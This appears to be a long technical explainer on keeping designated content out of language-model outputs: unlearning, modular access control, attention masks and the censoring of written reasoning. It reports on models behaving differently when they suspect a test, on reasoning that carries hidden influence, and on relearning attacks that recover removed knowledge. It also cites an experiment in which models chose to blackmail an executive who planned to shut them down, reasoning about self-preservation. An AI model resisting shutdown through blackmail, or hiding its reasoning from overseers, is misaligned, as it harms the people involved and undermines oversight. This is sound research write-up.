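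A direction for "test" may also partly reflect suspicion or concern about doing wrong, because tests of misbehaviour tend to involve both. Anthropic considers this less likely because its prompt pairs for Sonnet 4.5 never mention good or bad behaviour. That argument is weaker for the feature labelled "fake or suspicious content", which had some of the strongest effects. It is weaker still for one of the directions used on Mythos Preview, which came from descriptions of agents that behave differently when watched.

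With the "fake or suspicious content" feature suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 trained a model on user data marked "do not use" and wrote that this violated the policy, so the edit had not removed the rule from its reasoning. The edit may have removed a suspicion that the situation was fake, or it may have reduced the rule's influence on the model's actions.

Work on sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, suggests that such mixtures are common. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) found that a direction meant to reduce sycophantic agreement also reduced agreement with true statements, although the model represented the two kinds of agreement differently. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) reports that steering GPT-OSS-20B with sycophancy features raised its evaluation awareness about as much as steering it with scheming features.

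Evidence from unedited models avoids the problem of edits damaging the model. Anthropic sampled ten responses from the earlier snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 for each of the 100 main scenarios. Among responses that did not voice the belief that the model was being tested, the activity of the four features that had grown during training predicted whether the model would misbehave weakly, but better than chance. This correlation doesn't separate the belief from suspicion or ethical concern either.

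### A control that would separate them

Anthropic also raises the possibility that Opus 4.6 recognises misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test. In that case, the edit would remove a safeguard that also works in real use. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, that this should not be very difficult to test.

One way would be to apply the same edit to pairs of scenarios that offer the same temptation, where one looks like a test and the model takes the other for real. An edit that removes only the belief should change behaviour in the first kind and have no effect in the second, where there is no such belief to remove. An edit that weakens the model's ethical concern should increase misbehaviour in both. These invented figures for the rate of misaligned actions show the difference:

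| What the edit removes | Looks like a test: before → after | Looks real: before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Only the belief | 0% → 8% | 8% → 8% |
| Ethical concern | 0% → 8% | 8% → 16% |

A developer who ran only the scenarios that look like tests would see the same rise from 0% to 8% in both cases. In the first row, the edited model's behaviour in a test also matches the unedited model's behaviour in deployment, a property that Hua and colleagues could check in their model.

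The hard part is finding scenarios that the model believes are real. In Anthropic's measurements, only about 0.3% of Mythos Preview's turns in internal coding work showed signs that it believed it was being tested, compared with 7.6% of turns in the audits. Developers could start from real transcripts of such coding work, add an opportunity to misbehave, and keep only the versions in which the activations still show no sign of that belief.

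If the edit also raised misbehaviour in scenarios that look real, simpler tasks could help identify what else it had removed. A model that had lost its general suspicion should get worse at spotting fraudulent emails. One that had lost ethical concern should answer openly hypothetical ethical questions differently. General damage should also worsen performance on difficult reasoning tasks with no ethical content.

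## Can knowledge stored in the weights be switched off at inference?

A model's weights store what it learned in training, and they are the same for every request. An attention mask can't block this knowledge because it covers only positions in the context. If an operator put a span veto on every virology paper in the context, the model could still answer questions about viruses from its training.

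A model usually has no separate set of weights for one subject that could be removed. In ordinary training, the model predicts the next token of a text, and the training step adjusts every parameter slightly to improve that prediction. After billions of tokens, each parameter reflects texts on every subject. Researchers have therefore tried to control which parameters each text may change. If virology texts mostly change one small part of the model, an operator can switch that part off for the public and leave it on for a vetted laboratory.

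### One module for each body of data

Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, did this for companies whose employees may read different sets of documents. They extended noninterference to training data. Suppose the training data $D$ consists of domains $d_1, \dots, d_m$, and a user may access the domains in a set $a$. Let $M_D(a,x)$ be the probabilities that the model gives to possible outputs for a request $x$ after training on $D$. Then for any other training data $D'$,

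$$\text{if } d_j = d'_j \text{ for every } j \in a, \text{ then } M_D(a,x) = M_{D'}(a,x) \text{ for every } x.$$

Under this definition, a user's answers would stay the same if someone rewrote the documents that user may not access and retrained the model. The definition applies to text the model learned from, while the trust labels discussed earlier apply to text it reads at inference.

Tiwari and colleagues froze models trained on public data and trained a small add-on module, called an expert, on each domain. For each request, the system compares the user's text with a summary vector for each permitted domain, picks the three experts that fit best, and combines their predictions. By contrast, mixture-of-experts models normally learn how to choose experts from all their training data, so their choices could reveal something about forbidden documents.

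A faster version of this comparison seems to violate the paper's own definition. It sorts all the domains into clusters in advance, including those the user may not access, and then searches only the cluster closest to the user's text. Changing a forbidden document could move a permitted domain into a different cluster and change which experts run. The slower version avoids this by checking every permitted domain.

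They tested the design on GPT-2 with comments from 50 Reddit forums, treating each forum as a domain. Compared with the public model, perplexity was 11.5% lower when users could access one forum and about 38% lower when they could access all 50. Fine-tuning a single model on everything, with no access control, lowered perplexity by 48%. The design added at most 1.9% to the response time, but only because the three experts ran in parallel on three GPUs, each of which needed 12–13% more memory.

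The guarantee does not cover the public data used to train the frozen model. It suits a law firm's client files, but not hazardous knowledge that the model learned from published papers. Every document also needs the right domain label, because a mislabelled document trains the wrong expert.

### Selective Gradient Masking

Nobody can label all the public text on a subject correctly, and a history article may contain a paragraph of biology. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, designed Selective Gradient Masking (SGTM) to work with incomplete labels. They trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to confine biology to a removable part:

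1. In each layer, they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward units for biology.
2. On articles labelled as biology, the whole model made the predictions, but the training step set the gradient to zero for every parameter outside the reserved part. These articles could therefore change only the reserved parameters.
3. On a random tenth of the other articles, they set the reserved parameters to zero while the model made its predictions. This taught the rest of the model to work without them.
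4. On all remaining articles, they trained the whole model as usual.
5. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero for good.

Unlabelled biology text enters training at step 4, where it can change any parameter. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge from unlabelled text ends up outside the reserved part. They trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

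The likely reason is that the labelled text makes the reserved part good at Spanish early on, so later Spanish text mostly adjusts the parameters that already handle it. Gradient measurements support this explanation. Without masking, Spanish text changed the reserved parameters relatively more than the others.

The 0.7% figure may be too low. Removing parameters can make a model assign unreasonably low probabilities to Spanish words in general, which makes its Spanish look worse than it is. Shilov and colleagues correct for this in their main results but not in this measurement.

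An experiment on Wikipedia compared SGTM with two filters, one that dropped all biology articles and a stricter one that also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. At any level of general performance, the SGTM model was worse at biology than either filtered model. SGTM needed about 5–6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

They then retrained the models on an equal mix of biology and other text, and counted the steps each needed to predict biology text as well as a model trained on all of Wikipedia. The comparison included RMU, a method that makes a trained model unlearn a subject by disrupting its activations on text about that subject.

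| Method | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

The SGTM model needed as much retraining as a model that had never seen the articles. This may be partly because the SGTM model was slightly weaker overall. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a filtered model whose training they had stopped early to match the SGTM model's general performance, and the two recovered at similar rates in the later stages.

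Removing the parameters does not stop a model from using biology supplied in its context. Shilov and colleagues expect their models to share this weakness with filtered models. To block a subject completely, an operator would have to control both the weights and the context.

### Several subjects in one model

SGTM yields one model with the subject and one without it. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a collaboration between the company AE Studio and Anthropic, isolate several subjects in a single training run. Their method, Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), adds small modules next to the feed-forward network in every layer, one for each subject:

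$$h_{\text{out}} = E_1(h_{\text{in}}) + \sum_{i \ge 2} m_i\, E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

The main network $E_1$ always runs. The operator sets $m_i$ to 1 to switch on the module for subject $i$, or to 0 to switch it off.

During training on a virology text, the main network and the virology module predict the text together. Every training step updates the module, but only some steps update the shared parameters (half of them in the experiments on real subjects). On general text, training sometimes switches on a random module, so that the model works well with or without it.

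Virology texts therefore change the shared parameters, so GRAM does not meet Tiwari and colleagues' definition. Even if subject texts never updated the shared parameters directly, they could still have some influence, because when a module runs on general text, its output affects how the training step adjusts the other parameters.

Roland and colleagues score a model by comparing it with an ordinary model trained on all the data. The score is the fraction of its training that the ordinary model needed to reach the same prediction error, so a model that scores 0.6 on a subject predicts it as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. In their first experiment, they trained a 26-million-parameter model on children's stories, with separate modules for four topics, such as alien encounters. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as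 possible about the text it should forget.

| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering (a separate model for each setting) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The removed topics still score 0.77 because a model that has never read a story about aliens can predict most of the words in one. Filtering is the useful comparison, and it gives almost the same score.

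The results depend heavily on how often the topic's texts update the shared parameters. In a separate series of runs on the stories, the score for removed topics was 0.69 when those texts never updated the shared parameters and 0.89 when they always did. But the score for general stories also rose, from 0.90 to 0.97, because the extra text improved the shared parameters.

The second experiment used models of 800 million parameters and four real subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The training data had about 40 million tokens on each subject and 16 billion tokens of general text. GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering, both with a subject's module on and with it off. Filtering needed five training runs to produce five combinations of subjects, while GRAM needed only one run for four modules that can make 16 combinations. The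 model predicted virology as well with all four modules on as with the virology module alone.

A simpler method did about as well as GRAM in most tests. It trains a model on general text only, then freezes it and trains a small adapter for each subject. GRAM did better when several subjects were on at once and when labels were missing. With half the labels removed, GRAM scored 0.60 on switched-off subjects (lower is better), compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters, which had to treat unlabelled virology as general text.

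In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching off the modules put larger models further behind ordinary models of the same size on the switched-off subjects. But Roland and colleagues note that larger models are still better at those subjects than smaller ones, so a developer can't rely on this trend to keep a model's ability in virology below a fixed level of danger.

All these scores measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can carry out a dangerous task. Nobody yet knows how GRAM interacts with the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Anthropic has not applied GRAM to its production models. The bank would probably find religion harder to isolate than virology, because a model also learns about faiths from texts on history, food and family names.

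### Controlling which parameters run

Huang and Singh (2026), in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*, added a restricted part to a finished model. They froze all the parameters of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open mixture-of-experts model, and added 16 private experts to each of two layers. They trained only these experts and the small network that chooses among them, using examples of how to call software tools.

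The access control is a hard mask on the scores that decide which experts process a token. In those two layers, the mask sets the public experts' scores to minus infinity for authorised requests and the private experts' scores to minus infinity for all others. The server decides from trusted records whether a request is authorised, so nothing in the prompt can change the decision. It treats a missing or malformed record as a refusal. It also does not reuse a KV cache across permission levels, which prevents the leak through shared caches described earlier.

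As long as this software works correctly, an unauthorised request does not run any private expert. Huang and Singh tested 64 scenarios, including prompts that imitated administrators and batches that mixed both kinds of request. In 96 cases where the server should have refused access, no private expert ran.

This appears to satisfy Tiwari and colleagues' definition for the private training data. An unauthorised answer comes entirely from parameters that the private training did not change, so in exact arithmetic it can't depend on that data. On one benchmark, however, 99 of 100 outputs differed from the original model's, although no private expert had run. The server had processed the two sets of requests separately, so a likely cause is the kind of rounding differences that complicate tests of the span veto.

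Whether the private experts give authorised users a useful advantage is a separate question, which Huang and Singh tested on four sets of tool-use tasks:

| Model and test | Tasks | Success with public experts | Success with private experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, tasks similar to the training data | 100 | 56% | 61% |
| Qwen, ToolFailBench | 75 | 50.7% | 72.0% |
| Qwen, CCTU | 160 | 15.0% | 14.4% |
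| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, tasks similar to the training data | 100 | 9% | 36% |

The first difference is only five tasks and could be due to chance. On CCTU, whose tasks have complex constraints, authorised users did no better than anyone else, even though the access control worked perfectly. The guarantee covers which parameters run, not what a user can get from the public experts, so this method can restrict only abilities the original model lacks.

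The researchers also put an ordinary adapter behind a permission check. It improved ToolFailBench scores by about as much, but the software still ran 1,225 adapter operations on unauthorised requests, compared with 2.9 million on authorised ones. This was probably a fault in the software rather than a flaw of adapters in general, but someone checking only the answers might never have noticed it.

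### Unlearning after training

Ordinary training does not put a model's hazardous knowledge in a separate module, so removing that knowledge means changing the weights. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this with the help of a copy of the model. They make the copy's attention less selective by dividing all its attention scores by a number $\tau$ greater than 1 before the softmax.

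With $\tau = 2.3$, one of the values Zare Zade and colleagues used, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give attention weights of 48%, 31% and 20%, instead of 67%, 24% and 9%. Recalling a fact, such as where an author was born, seems to require sharp attention to a few tokens, while predicting words such as "the" does not. The copy therefore loses facts but stays fairly fluent. The researchers train the original model to match the copy on the text it should forget and to keep its usual predictions on other text. The finished model uses ordinary attention, so the method changes the model's weights rather than applying a mask.

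On MUSE, a benchmark for removing copyrighted text, they compared the result with a model that had never trained on the forgotten news articles. These are the scores for repeating the articles word for word and for answering questions about them:

| Model | Repeating the articles | Answering questions about them |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 57.9 | 64.4 |
| After attention smoothing (two versions) | 8.3 and 8.8 | 48.0 and 46.8 |
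| Never trained on the articles | 20.2 | 32.8 |

The method removed only a little over half of the extra knowledge about what the articles said. It also made the model worse at continuing the articles than a model that had never seen them. This is also a departure from how the model would behave without the articles, even though it might look like more thorough forgetting, and it could reveal which articles someone wanted removed.

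Unlearning also applies to everyone who uses the model. An operator who wants to give a vetted laboratory access to the original knowledge has to keep a second copy of the model or store the weight changes separately.

### Relearning tests

The scores above come from the model's outputs, so they can't show whether the knowledge is still in the weights. *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say* (2025) presents another unlearning method based on attention, and acknowledges that traces of the knowledge may remain in the model. A relearning test checks for such traces by training the model a little more and seeing whether the knowledge comes back. Anyone who can download a model can use the same kind of training to recover what its developer tried to remove.

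Suppressed knowledge often comes back when a model is retrained. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports modest retraining of versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had unlearned hazardous biology and cybersecurity. Accuracy on the forgotten questions rose by 27 percentage points in models unlearned with RMU and by 30 in those unlearned with a variant of it. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026), a memorised secret returned within one to three training steps, whichever part of the model the researchers had edited to suppress it. A probe could read the secret from the edited model's activations even before retraining.

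Recovery alone doesn't prove that the knowledge was still there, because training on a fact also teaches it to a model that never learned it. Shilov and colleagues therefore included filtered models to measure how long it takes to learn the subject from scratch. Another approach is to retrain on text that doesn't contain the forgotten facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that models recovered forgotten answers after training on harmless questions about other people in the same format, but not after training on text about the same people in a different format. The harmless questions could not have taught the missing facts, so the models must have retained them.

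A model can also pass a relearning test because unlearning has damaged it so badly that it struggles to learn anything. The test therefore has to measure its performance on other subjects as well.

Some newer methods resist relearning better. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) compares versions of a model that had forgotten equally well before retraining, and finds that retraining recovered less knowledge from the version that used its method. The method in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) slowed relearning more than several older ones did, but the model still recovered the forgotten text more readily than a model never trained on it.

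## How does blocked content still shape the answer?

Retraining can restore suppressed knowledge, but blocked content can also influence an answer without retraining. Sometimes the block is incomplete. In other cases, it works as designed, but the content influences the answer through a route the block was not meant to close.

### Inferring the content from what remains

Suppose the bank puts a span veto on the sentence that states each applicant's religion but leaves the postcode readable. Half of the applicants live in the north of the city, where 80% belong to religion A and 20% to religion B. The other half live in the south, where the shares are reversed. The bank's past decisions were biased. Among applicants with the same finances, staff approved 50% of members of religion A and 70% of members of religion B.

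A model that learned to imitate these decisions, and now has only the postcode to go on, would predict the average for each area:

- North: 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 70% = 54%
- South: 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 70% = 66%

At these rates, the model would approve 56.4% of applicants from A and 63.6% of those from B. Masking religion reduces the gap from 20 percentage points to 7.2.

In general, let $p$ be the probability that an applicant belongs to A given everything the model may read, and let $\pi$ be A's share of all applicants. The fraction of the original gap that survives is

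$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{\pi(1-\pi)}.$$

This fraction is 0 if the permitted text gives no clue to the religion and 1 if the text always identifies it. With the postcode alone, the fraction is 0.09/0.25, or 36%. If the text also includes first names, and they are an equally good clue and independent of postcode within each religion, the fraction rises to 53% and the gap to 10.6 points.

Span vetoes, deletion and trust labels leave this route open, because the postcode is permitted. An activation edit can close it only if the model infers the religion and represents it in a form that the edit removes. A model trained on the bank's past decisions may instead have learned to link the postcode to refusal without representing religion.

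A model can also sometimes infer facts that were removed from its training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples that gave the distance or compass direction between "City 50337" and known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. No example named the hidden city. A single distance places it on a circle, but several distances together determine its location. After training, the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and answer questions about its country and food, with no distances in the prompt and no written reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues call the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models, and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. Both models are now far behind the best, so these results probably understate what current models can infer.

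Unlearned facts can also return by inference from facts the model retains. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) calls unlearning superficial if the retained facts still imply the unlearned one, and deep if they do not. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, give an example from the Harry Potter novels. A model may lose the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings but retain the fact that Arthur and Molly are the parents of both.

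Their method searches the model for such chains of facts, then chooses the cheapest set of facts that breaks every chain it has found. The cost of removing a fact is the model's confidence in it. These invented figures show how the choice works:

| Chain | Confidence in the fact about Ron | Confidence in the fact about Ginny |
|---|---|---|
| Through Arthur | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Through Molly | 0.95 | 0.70 |

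Each chain breaks if the model loses either of its facts, so removing both facts about Ginny breaks the chains with the least loss of other knowledge. To forget that she is Ron's sister, the model also has to forget who her parents are.

Wang and colleagues tested this method on Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B and found that it produced much deeper forgetting than removing the target facts alone. However, the method can break only the chains that the search finds. Their criterion also measures only whether the model still knows each fact in a chain, not whether it would ever combine them.

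A model can also recover a whole technique. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, made three open models unlearn 20 well-known algorithms, one at a time. They then set programming problems that called for the missing algorithm and let the models run code and revise their attempts. At least one model solved the problems for 11 of the 20 without hints. These are the success rates for five of the algorithms, each over 128 attempts:

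| Unlearned algorithm | Purpose | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadane | Largest sum within a list | 96.1% | 82.8% | 98.4% |
| Huffman | Compressing data | 93.8% | 0.0% | 99.2% |
| Dijkstra | Shortest routes | 55.5% | 8.6% | 88.3% |
| Prim | Cheapest connected network | 0.0% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Strassen | Fast matrix multiplication | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

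With step-by-step hints, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and Gemma solved problems for all 20 at least some of the time.

The experiment can't show whether a model reinvented an algorithm or partly remembered it, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that unlearning may have left traces. To make the models forget, they trained them on questions about the algorithms, not on programming problems that needed them, so more thorough unlearning might have prevented some of the successes. But an operator who wanted to remove the ability would have failed whether the model reinvented the algorithm or remembered it. The simpler algorithms were generally the easiest to recover, which suggests that unlearning works best against knowledge that is hard to derive.

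### Compensation inside the network

When researchers disable one part of a model, later parts often make up for some of the loss. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues named this self-repair the Hydra effect in a 2023 paper, after they disabled one attention layer and found that another layer compensated. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), Rushing and Nanda disabled single attention heads and found self-repair in several model families. The repair was incomplete and varied a lot between prompts.

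Rescaling can restore part of a disabled head's effect on the answer. Before a transformer computes its logits, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose the stream has a component of 6 in the direction of the right answer and 8 in an unrelated direction. Its length is 10, so the answer's component is 0.6 after rescaling. Now someone disables a head that contributed 3 of the 6. If the scale stayed the same, the answer's component would fall to 0.3. But the stream's length is now only about 8.5, so the component is 0.35. Rescaling has restored about a sixth of the loss, even though the rest of the model behaved as before. Rushing and Nanda found that this effect can restore up to about 30% of a head's direct contribution. They traced another part of the repair to small groups of neurons.

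Other parts of the model can compensate for an edit to a single layer, head or direction, because they may hold the same content. A model trained against a probe can also learn to represent the content in a form that the probe doesn't detect.

Later layers cannot compensate for the span veto because they can draw only on permitted text and the model's own knowledge. If the model still gives the right answer, it has inferred or guessed it.

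Self-repair also makes it harder to tell what a model uses. If disabling a component hardly changes the answer, the component may have been irrelevant, or it may have mattered and other components compensated for its loss.

### Closing one path and leaving another open

Information can also get around a mask, as in the toy example with B, C and D. If information from a question can reach the answer either directly or through the text in between, blocking one path may leave the answer unchanged, and a tester might wrongly conclude that the answer doesn't depend on the question.

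A masking experiment by Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, needs careful interpretation for this reason. They asked models to answer without a chain of thought, but inserted filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 100, between the question and the answer. The filler was the same for every question, so its text held no information about any of them. It still raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy at multiplying four-digit numbers from 71.8% to 81.8%.

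One explanation is that the model works on the problem at the filler's positions. To test this, the researchers stopped the filler in Qwen3-235B from attending to anything before it, including the question:

| Condition | Accuracy at multiplication |
|---|---|
| No filler | 57.3% |
| Filler that could attend to the question | 60.9% |
| Filler that could attend to nothing earlier | 60.7% |

Further runs blocked the filler from attending to particular parts of the earlier context, such as the worked examples or the question. Accuracy changed by no more than about two percentage points, and in some runs it rose. These changes are too small to interpret individually, because accuracy without any mask ranged from 47.2% to 50.8% across four runs that seem to have used the same set-up.

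The mask in this experiment blocked only the indirect route from the question through the filler to the answer. The answer's position could still attend to the question directly, so the experiment does not show that the question got past a mask. In this setting, the filler's benefit did not depend on the indirect route. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the extra tokens may have helped by changing how the model distributed its attention or by shifting positions.

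Blocked content can get past a partial mask through open paths of this kind, but not past a span veto or deletion. With either of those, the model would have none of that content to process, however much filler it generated.

### The written reasoning

A mask covers the passage but not what the model has already written about it. Suppose the bank applies its mask only after the model has written "His evening duties at the temple may limit his overtime." This sentence lies outside the marked span, so the answer's tokens can attend to it. Recomputing the cache would remove the passage's traces from the cached states but not the sentence itself. The bank would have to discard everything the model wrote after first reading the passage, including any saved summaries or notes.

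Reasoning can also carry the influence of content it never mentions. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, gave a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a statement that a professor favours answer B. They chose 40 questions on which the hint made the model pick the suggested answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each question, they took one chain of thought that led to the suggested answer without mentioning the hint, and did the following:

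1. They removed the hint from the prompt.
2. They gave the model the question and the first sentence of the old reasoning.
3. They had it finish the reasoning and answer 100 times.
4. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

The more of the old reasoning the model received, the more often it chose the suggested answer, even though the hint was gone. The rise was usually gradual, with no single sentence responsible. The model also wrote "Wait" 30% less often when it had a hint, which suggests the hint made it less likely to reconsider.

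However, the gradual rise is not specific to hints. Macar and colleagues selected reasoning that ended in the suggested answer, and any argument for an answer should make that answer more likely as it goes on. Comparing this reasoning with unhinted reasoning that reached the same wrong answer would show how much the hint added. Removing the hint afterwards did not undo its effect, which is the more important result for masking.

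A similar pattern appeared in a hiring experiment. Qwen3-8B evaluated résumés that were identical except for the candidate's name, which suggested a Black or White man or woman. Some kinds of sentence in its reasoning, such as a remark that the candidate was overqualified, made an interview less likely. On average, differences in which kinds of sentence appeared accounted for 77.5% of the gap in decisions between Black women and White men. This is a statistical association, and it was significant for only five of the eight résumés. Still, reading one chain of thought is a poor check for bias, because "overqualified" is an ordinary reason to reject someone and the bias appears only when someone compares many evaluations.

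A model may use content without leaving any trace of it in the text. Baherwani and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 to multiply two numbers but to write "N/A" if the product was odd. It had to answer immediately, with no written reasoning. It followed the rule for 33.5% of the odd products without filler and 44.5% with it, and its accuracy on the other problems did not fall. This rule is fairly easy to apply because a product is odd exactly when both numbers are odd, which the model can tell from their last digits. On two harder rules it succeeded at most 10% of the time. The result shows that a model can act on a simple fact without writing it down, but not that it can carry out long hidden calculations.

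The researchers also tried to train Qwen3-235B to work on one question inside its written reasoning about another. In every version, the model earned the reward some other way. This more elaborate kind of hidden reasoning did not emerge easily, at least in this model.

Written reasoning can carry a blocked passage's influence past masks that start late, filters that look for forbidden words, and checks of whether the reasoning mentions the passage. A block applied from the beginning prevents this, because the model then writes its reasoning without access to the passage.

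### Lucassen's test of censored reasoning

Lucassen proposed testing whether a model can work around a block on what it writes, to find out whether "forbidden thoughts" can be kept out of its reasoning. The tester gives the model a task with a known step-by-step solution and blocks a step that the solution needs, discarding the forbidden text whenever the model produces it and sampling again.

His example is finding the prime factors of 20. The usual method is to divide by 2 to get 10, then by 2 again to get 5, and answer 2, 2 and 5. The tester forbids any factor that is not prime, which rules out "10" but none of the numbers in the answer. A model that doesn't adapt might write "12" instead, continue from there and answer 2, 2, 2 and 3. A model that works around the block might notice that something is wrong, spell out "ten" and get the right answer.

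If the model succeeds on the test by inventing a substitute for the forbidden text, the censorship has not controlled its reasoning. If it fails, the censorship may have damaged an ability the operator needs, and Lucassen suspected this damage would grow over long tasks.

His example would now be too easy. In tests by Baherwani and colleagues, GPT-5.5 multiplied four-digit numbers correctly 98.5% of the time without a chain of thought or filler, though this figure may be slightly too high because the researchers discarded answers in which the model had reasoned anyway. A model this capable could factorise 20 without writing any steps, so a right answer would not show that it had evaded the censorship. The test should use problems that the model can't solve without written reasoning, and should measure how well the model does when it has to answer at once.

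Nobody appears to have published results from this exact test. The later experiments by Lucassen and colleagues covered stepping back and unstable preferences but not censorship. Several other studies have run similar tests.

In *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) blocked nine words that often express doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check", in the output of two models distilled from DeepSeek R1. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell by around 10%. The models sometimes used substitutes, such as "hold on" for "wait" and "let me verify" for "let me check", and kept questioning their work. Lucassen's forbidden thoughts also involve reconsidering, so this is some evidence that blocking the usual words would not reliably prevent them.

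*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) penalised a similar list of words, including "hold on", but found almost no loss of accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, while the answers became about 1,000 tokens shorter. The two studies used different models, word lists and strengths of suppression, any of which could explain the different results. Many of the doubts these words express may also have been unnecessary. When Kim and colleagues examined corrections that models had made without any visible error, only about a quarter were in reasoning that had actually gone wrong.

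Banning words can have a larger effect when those words help the model recall what it knows. In a version of their experiment without unlearning, Zhao and colleagues only stopped models from writing the names of the algorithms. Success rates fell by 19–39%, although the knowledge in the weights was untouched. The names apparently helped the models recall the methods, and the models did not always find another way to do so.

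*Investigating encoded reasoning in LLMs*, a one-week student project, imposed the most severe restriction by limiting Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to emojis in its reasoning about school mathematics problems. The model still did better than with no reasoning, but the project found little sign that the emojis stood for steps in the solution. The paper suggests that the extra tokens mainly gave the model more computation, as filler does. Better accuracy under censorship therefore does not prove that a model has invented a code.

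Macar and colleagues used the method closest to Lucassen's, but blocked ideas instead of particular words. In their scenario, an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The researchers took chains of thought in which four models decided to blackmail the executive, removed a sentence and let the model continue. If a sentence with a similar meaning appeared later, they removed that too, and counted the removals needed before the idea stopped reappearing.

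Statements about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four removals, fewer than any other kind, and losing them hardly changed how often the models chose blackmail. Statements in which the models planned the blackmail were harder to remove, and losing them had a larger effect. This is a problem for censoring reasoning, because the statements that most affected the decision were also among the most likely to return. The method may also miss some returns, because it uses a separate model to judge whether two sentences have similar meanings, and that model could fail to recognize an unusual rewording.

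### A broken guarantee or one that never applied

Suppose the bank uses the span veto and later finds that applicants from religion A still get fewer loans than applicants from religion B with the same finances. To find out why, it can start with the substitution test described earlier.

If any activation outside the span differs, the guarantee fails because the software doesn't meet a condition of the proof. For instance, one head may have no mask, or the server may have reused states cached before the veto applied. Engineers can find and repair the fault, then rerun the test to check the repair.

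If all the activations match, the veto is working and the difference comes from something it didn't cover. This could be the postcode, the length of the marked span or an association in the weights. The bank can look for the cause by changing the permitted details one at a time and checking whether the decision changes. A stronger mask on the same sentence wouldn't help, because its content already has no influence. The bank would have to designate more content, retrain the model or accept some influence from the postcode.

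The same distinction applies to other methods. LEACE's guarantee covers only linear probes, so it still holds if a nonlinear classifier recovers the religion after the edit. But if a linear probe beats a constant guess on the data used to fit the edit, the edit was calculated incorrectly. Huang and Singh's server would break its guarantee if it ran a private expert for an unauthorised user, but the guarantee would still hold if the public experts could already do the same task without it.

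Instructions, steering and most unlearning methods do not guarantee that blocked content will have no effect on the answer. When the content does affect the answer, the operator learns only that the method fails at least some of the time, and has to measure how often.

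## How much capability does blocking content cost?

Even a block that keeps the content out completely can reduce the model's performance. Part of the loss occurs because the model lacks information that would have helped it, and no method can avoid this. The rest occurs because the model is running in a state that its training did not prepare it for, and more training or better engineering can reduce this part. Blocking can also add computing time, separately from any loss in performance. Gupta's label-based mask doubles response time, and SGTM requires 5–6% more training computation.

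### The value of the missing information

Let $X$ be the text the model may read, $C$ the designated content and $Y$ the fact that decides which answer is right. If $u(a,Y)$ is the score for answer $a$, the best average scores that any reader could reach with and without the content are

$$V_{\text{with}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,Y) \mid X, C]\right], \qquad V_{\text{without}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,Y) \mid X]\right].$$

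The loss from not having the content is $\Delta = V_{\text{with}} - V_{\text{without}}$. It is never negative, because a reader who has the content can always answer as if it were missing.

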